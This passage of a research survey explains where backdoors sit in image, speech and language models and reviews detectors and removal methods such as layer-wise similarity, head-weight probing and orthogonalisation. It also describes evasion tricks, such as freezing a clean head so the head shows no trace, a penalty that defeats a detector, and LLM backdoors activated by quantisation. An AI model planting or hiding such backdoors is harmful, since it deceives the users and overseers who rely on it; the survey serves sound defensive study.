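| Connector | 59.0% | 85.3% | 0.0% | 19.1% |
| Language model | 0.0% | 57.1% | 0.0% | 17.2% |

The model chooses among six emotions, so the two lowest emotion figures are close to chance. The encoder alone could carry both backdoors, but the language model alone could carry only the emotion backdoor, and only moderately well. Protecting one part from the poisoned data did not help much, because the other two parts still learned the backdoor, with success rates of at least 84%.

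On transcription, an encoder trained while the rest of the model was clean and frozen learned to make the model output the attacker's sentence 95.9% of the time. When the encoder had instead learned the backdoor together with the other parts, training those parts on clean data removed the effect completely. This is probably because an encoder trained on its own has to turn the trigger into signals that a clean language model already responds to, while parts trained together can develop a signal that works only between them.

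The reasoning from the speech model also applies to the trunk and head of an image classifier. If the trunk learns a backdoor under a frozen clean head, it has to give triggered inputs features like those of the target class, so the backdoor should survive a new head. If both parts are trained together, the backdoor may depend on both, as patch triggers on ResNet-18 apparently did. If only the head can change, the backdoor has to be in the head. The location depends on which layers could change while the network learned the backdoor, and also on the trigger, as the colour filter and the dynamic trigger show.

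## Tracing the trigger from layer to layer

Layer substitution tests which weights a backdoor depends on. Researchers can also leave the network unchanged, feed it images with and without the trigger, and compare the activations at each layer. In convolutional networks, the activations for triggered images come to resemble those of the target class only in the later layers. Depending on the network, this change is completed either before the head or within it.

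### When triggered images start to resemble the target class

A network backdoored to output "airplane" gives that label to both a real airplane and an automobile with the trigger, but for different reasons. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, looked for the layers at which the network's representations of such images differ most. They tested ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, a compact convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The six attacks they tested used a small patch, a blended noise pattern, a clean-label patch, a warp (WaNet), and two kinds of pattern that vary from image to image, one invisible and one visible.

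At each layer, they averaged the activations of clean target-class images to obtain a centroid, c. They then compared the activations a of each test image with it:

similarity = (a · c) / (‖a‖ ‖c‖)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, whatever their size, and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the dog-and-cat example, the centroid for clean cats is (0, 4, 0). If the trigger has its own channel, a triggered dog gives (4, 0, 10), which has a similarity of 0 to that centroid. If the trigger activates the cat channel, the dog gives (4, 9, 0), and the similarity is 0.91. Similarity at the end of the trunk can therefore help distinguish a dedicated channel from a shared one.

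In the second half of each network, clean target-class images moved toward the centroid first, and triggered images followed a little later. The gap between them was therefore widest at one of these later layers, though not always the last one before the head. The widest gap was usually at the layer where the similarity of clean images rose most steeply, or at one of the two layers before it. The exception was the warp on traffic signs with MobileNetV2.

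A defender can find the steepest rise without knowing the trigger, and Jebreel and colleagues used this to build a detector. The detector adds up an image's similarities at the three layers and flags the image if the sum is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the average for clean images of the predicted class. Averaged over the six attacks, it caught 98.09% of triggered images on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, with false alarms on 1.34% of clean ones. On traffic signs with MobileNetV2, it caught all triggered images, with false alarms on 5.92% of clean ones.

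For two attacks on the CIFAR-10 network, they also ran the detector on one layer at a time. They counted each block of convolutions as one layer, which gives ten layers.

| Layer used | Warp: triggered images caught | Visible changing pattern: triggered images caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01% | 61.09% |
| 6 | 0.00% | 78.65% |
| 7 | 68.82% | 88.81% |
| 8 | 98.08% | 99.65% |
| 9 (end of the trunk) | 59.82% | 99.10% |
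| 10 (head) | 0.00% | 2.36% |

The low figures for the head are expected, because the network has by then assigned both kinds of image to the same class. At layer 9, the end of the trunk, many images with the warp already resembled the target class, but nearly all of those with the changing pattern were still recognisably different from it. For the changing pattern, much of the processing that assigned images to the target class must therefore have happened in the head.

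The patch on traffic signs is a clearer case of a change inside the trunk. The detector caught 1.31% of triggered signs when it used only the last layer before the head, compared with 99.99% when it used the layers it normally selects. An older detector that groups images by their features improved from 0.3% to 96.32% when it used an earlier layer. At the end of this trunk, triggered signs apparently had nearly the same features as real signs of the target class. A new head trained on clean signs would probably put triggered signs in the target class too, but Jebreel and colleagues did not retrain any heads.

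The poisoning rate made little difference to detection. For the patch on CIFAR-10, the detector caught between 99.3% and 99.9% of triggered images at every rate from 1% to 10%. But Min and colleagues' last-layer retraining failed at the lower rates. They plotted only the features that enter the head, so if their networks behaved similarly, the entanglement they saw at those rates may exist only near the end of the trunk.

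The direction of the activations also mattered more than their size. The detector caught 99.12% of images triggered by the visible changing pattern when it used cosine similarity, but only 53.13% when it used ordinary distance. So although large activations help some triggers override the object, triggered images also differ in which channels are active.

These measurements are correlational, because Jebreel and colleagues did not change any layer to see whether the backdoor stopped working. The layer where triggered images move toward the target class may not be the layer that poisoning altered. For example, an earlier layer may have added a small signal that an ordinary later layer turns into target-class features.

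Some of the gap in the middle layers would exist without any trigger, because a triggered automobile image still shows an automobile rather than an airplane. The study compared triggered images only with clean images of the target class. Plotting clean automobiles as well would separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of the object shown.

A wide gap is typical of these backdoors but not essential, because an attacker can deliberately reduce it. Jebreel and colleagues added a training penalty that pulls triggered images toward the target centroid at every layer. At a penalty weight of 0.9, the detector still caught 94.20%. At 0.91, it caught only 24.20% and the ASR was still 96.41%, but clean accuracy had dropped from 91.45% to 79.97%.

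### Traces in the head's weights

A head never receives the image, so it can't detect a yellow square in the pixels. Its weights can still reveal a backdoor, because poisoned training usually changes them. By the gradient formula, each triggered image labelled as class t adds a positive multiple of its features to the weights for t. If the features are never negative, this can only raise those weights, and it raises them most on the channels the trigger activates most strongly.

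*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* proposed looking for this trace by checking whether one class has an unusually high average weight in the final layer. In the dog-and-cat head, the weights are (0, 1, 1) for "cat" and (1, 0, 0) for "dog", so the average for "cat", the target class, is twice that for "dog".

The average alone turns out to be unreliable. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, tested it on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean image classifiers. It detected 64.08% of the backdoors, with false alarms on 11.43% of the clean networks. It worked well on GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, but failed on vision transformers and on a variant of ResNet-18. To explain this, they write the condition for a successful attack on an image x of class j as

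(w_t − w_j) · φ(x) + (w_t − w_j) · δ + (b_t − b_j) ≥ Δ

Here δ is the trigger's displacement of the features and Δ is the lead the target class needs. The first term is normally negative, because a clean image of class j usually scores higher for j than for the target. The other two terms have to outweigh it. Training can achieve this by producing a larger δ in the trunk, or by changing the head so that the target's weights align with δ or the target's constant, b_t, is higher. In one ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, the average weight looked normal but the target class had the largest constant.

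Their detector, DFBScanner, therefore combines up to 62 statistics of the final layer, including the spread and length of each class's weights and the size of its constant. On the same networks, it detected 97.17% of the backdoors with a false alarm rate of 0.95%, and it took about a millisecond per network. On a larger set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean networks, the detection rate was the same, but the false alarm rate rose to 4.19%.

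*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents HTell, which tests how the head behaves instead of measuring its weights. HTell feeds random numbers into the head in place of features and averages the probability each class receives. If one class receives far more than its share, HTell reports a backdoor.

The dog-and-cat head shows why this can work. Suppose each of the three features is a random number between 0 and 1. The "dog" score is the first number and the "cat" score is the sum of the other two, so "cat" has the higher score five times out of six. In a clean head, where the trigger weight is zero, each class has the higher score half the time.

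HTell detected 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones. Most of the attacks poisoned 10% of the training data. In a separate test with patch triggers on three sizes of ResNet, HTell detected all 48 backdoored networks at a poisoning rate of 10% and 43 of 48 at 1%. It also detected 87 of 88 networks backdoored with either of two attacks designed to evade detection. One of these attacks keeps triggered images close to clean ones in feature space.

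These high detection rates suggest that ordinary poisoning usually changes the head as well as the trunk, but the backdoor may not need the changed head. The trunk may detect the trigger and produce features that even a clean head would assign to the target class, while poisoned training also strengthens the link between those features and that class in the head.

A backdoor may also leave no trace in the head, so a detector that examines only the head would miss it. If the trigger activates the cat channel, the head needs only its ordinary weights, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and it splits random features evenly between the two classes. An attacker can guarantee this outcome by freezing a clean head while training the trunk, as in *BackWeak*.

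Both detectors were also calibrated on other networks known to be clean or backdoored, which many defenders don't have. HTell used 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks, and DFBScanner used 160 clean and 864 backdoored ones. In the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis works best on smaller models when such reference sets are available. On large, complex models, the backdoor's traces in the weights became statistically insignificant, and methods that reconstruct the trigger did better.

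The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are exploitable shortcuts that a network learns without any attacker, such as associating cows with grass. An unusual pattern in the weights may therefore come from one of these shortcuts rather than a planted backdoor.

### Backdoor directions in vision transformers

Testing vision transformers can show whether any of this depends on convolution. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares and turns each into a list of numbers, called a token. It adds a class token, which collects information from the other tokens, and the head uses this token to predict the class. Each block of the network contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a small fully connected network, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's existing numbers instead of replacing them.

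Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, looked for the trigger in these running totals. They studied a standard model with twelve blocks, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) or Tiny ImageNet. They knew the trigger, so they could give the network each image with and without it and calculate

r = average of [activations with trigger − activations without trigger]

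at each layer. This is the average of the trigger's displacement over many images, and they call it the backdoor direction. They calculated it both for the class token alone and for all tokens together.

To test whether the direction r causes the backdoor's behaviour, they added it to the activations of clean images (a technique called steering) and counted how many the network then assigned to the target class. They also subtracted r from the activations of triggered images to see whether the network recognised the objects again.

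In a further test, they removed the direction from the weights. With r scaled to length 1, they replaced each weight matrix W that writes into the running totals with

W_new = W − r rᵀ W

After this change, called orthogonalisation, the layer can no longer write anything along r. If r were (0, 0, 1) in the dog-and-cat example, the edit would set the third feature to zero and leave the other two unchanged. Karayalçin and colleagues applied orthogonalisation to the initial embedding layer and to the output weights of every attention layer and fully connected network.

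The table covers the 33 networks whose ASR was at least 90% before any change.

| Measurement | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | All 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ASR | 97.6% | 96.9% | 99.0% | 97.7% |
| Clean images sent to target by adding r to the class token | 59.3% | 62.1% | 89.0% | 67.6% |
| Clean images sent to target by adding r to all tokens | 96.5% | 87.5% | 99.5% | 93.7% |
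| ASR after orthogonalisation | 0.3% | 15.9% | 1.3% | 6.7% |
| Clean accuracy before orthogonalisation | 95.4% | 78.6% | 70.7% | 82.8% |
| Clean accuracy after orthogonalisation | 93.9% | 78.0% | 70.4% | 82.0% |

Adding the direction was enough to produce the backdoor's behaviour without a trigger in the image, which pruning experiments cannot show. Orthogonalisation also showed that most of these backdoors needed the direction. After orthogonalisation, the network classified 64.7% of triggered images correctly, up from 2.1%, so information about the object had survived, as in the clipping experiments.

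Orthogonalisation reduced the ASR to below 5% for every attack except the blended trigger on CIFAR-100. Subtracting r during classification worked less well than editing the weights. Even when the researchers subtracted r from all tokens, the network recognised only 53.8% of the objects in triggered images.

The CIFAR-10 accuracy figures also suggest that the direction is largely separate from the features of the target class. If removing it had left the network unable to recognise that class, accuracy would have fallen by nearly ten points, but it fell by 1.5. The other two datasets are less informative because a single class makes up only 1% of the images in CIFAR-100 and 0.5% in Tiny ImageNet.

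Orthogonalisation changes weights throughout the trunk at once, so it cannot show which layer detects the trigger. To find out, Karayalçin and colleagues added r at one layer at a time and found that the results differed by type of trigger.

With fixed triggers, such as a patch or a blended picture, adding r to all tokens worked from the earliest layers. Adding it to the class token had little effect in the early layers, then became much more successful over two or three later layers. A patch occupies only certain squares of the image, and a blended picture looks different in each square, so the network has to detect different things in different tokens before it can combine them.

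The signal reached the class token earlier when the trigger was faint and spread over the whole image, as with the warp, SSBA's invisible patterns and BPP, which slightly coarsens the image's colours. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest the network can detect such small disturbances in each token separately. For SSBA, the class token began to carry the signal around the fifth or sixth layer on all three datasets. The same attack generally produced a similar curve at different poisoning rates.

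Adding the average difference to every token in the first layer is almost the same as adding the trigger to the image, and the rest of the network can process it as usual. The early success with fixed triggers therefore doesn't mean that the early layers had already detected them. The rise in the class token is better evidence of when the network has gathered the trigger's signal into the part the head uses.

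Two other transformers, DeiT-S and Swin-S, showed the same contrast on Tiny ImageNet. Steering through the class token worked only in the last few layers for a patch, but from around the middle layers onward for the warp. Swin-S has no class token, so the researchers used the average over all tokens instead.

The network's weights also reflect this difference. Karayalçin and colleagues compared each class's weights in the head with the output weights of the early layers. A strong match means an early layer writes directly in the direction the head uses for that class. The comparison easily revealed the target class for the warp and BPP, and sometimes for SSBA, but not for TrojanNN, which uses a patch. For the faint triggers, the evidence of the backdoor was therefore in how the early layers relate to the head.

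The researchers also searched for small pixel changes that would make the network classify triggered images differently, and found further evidence that it uses these directions. The changes returned between 20% and 50% of the images to their original class. In the later layers, the changes moved the activations strongly against the backdoor direction, even for images that ended up in some other class.

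All these results depend on knowing the trigger, so the method is more useful for explaining backdoors than for defending against them. The results also show that a backdoor can depend on the trunk even in a network without convolution, since editing a transformer's trunk removed nearly all of these backdoors without changing the head's weights.

### CLIP and language models

CLIP comes in both convolutional and transformer versions, which makes a more direct comparison possible. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InverTune*, attacked four versions with BadCLIP and reconstructed a trigger for each. They then measured how much this trigger changed the average activations of each part of the image encoder, relative to their size on clean images:

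change = ‖average with trigger − average without trigger‖ / ‖average without trigger‖

In the two ResNets, the response was concentrated in the last of four stages. The change in that stage was 1.38 in the smaller ResNet-50 and 1.18 in the larger ResNet-101, compared with at most 0.18 and 0.15 in the other stages. The last stage is convolutional, so the result concerns the end of the trunk, not the head.

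In the two transformers, the response was strongest before the middle of the network and was spread over several blocks. In ViT-B/16, the change was between 0.30 and 0.34 in the fourth, fifth and sixth of twelve blocks and 0.17 in the last. In ViT-B/32, the change was largest in the fourth and fifth blocks, at 0.38 and 0.36.

Part of this contrast may come from how Sun and colleagues divided the networks. Each ResNet stage contains several blocks, so four measurements cannot show how the response develops within a stage.

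Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned only the most responsive units in the selected layers, training them to respond similarly to images with and without the reconstructed trigger. The ASR fell from 98.36% to 0.49% in ResNet-50 and from 99.90% to 0.09% in ViT-B/16, while clean accuracy fell by about 3 and 7 points, respectively. Changing those units was enough to suppress the backdoor, but the researchers did not fine-tune the same number of units in other layers for comparison.

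In language models, the effect can be spread through the whole network. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, studied backdoors that stay inactive until a user quantises the model, which means rounding its weights to save memory. They calculated how rounding changed each weight, then shifted the original weights the opposite way before rounding them again. In Gemma-2B, which has 18 blocks, they applied this correction separately to the first, middle and last six blocks, and the ASR fell each time. A moderate correction reduced it sharply in the early or middle blocks. The ASR fell more gradually when they corrected the late blocks, but a correction about ten times as large there suppressed the backdoor most. Since rounding the weights activates these backdoors, the result may not apply to backdoors that respond to a pattern in the input.
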